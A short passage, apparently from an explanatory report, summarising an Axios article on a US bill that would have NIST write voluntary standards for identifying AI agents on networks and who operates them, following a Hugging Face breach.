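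A bill from representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would address that problem from the victim's side. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it would give NIST, the US standards agency, a year to write standards for identifying agents on a network and who is behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.
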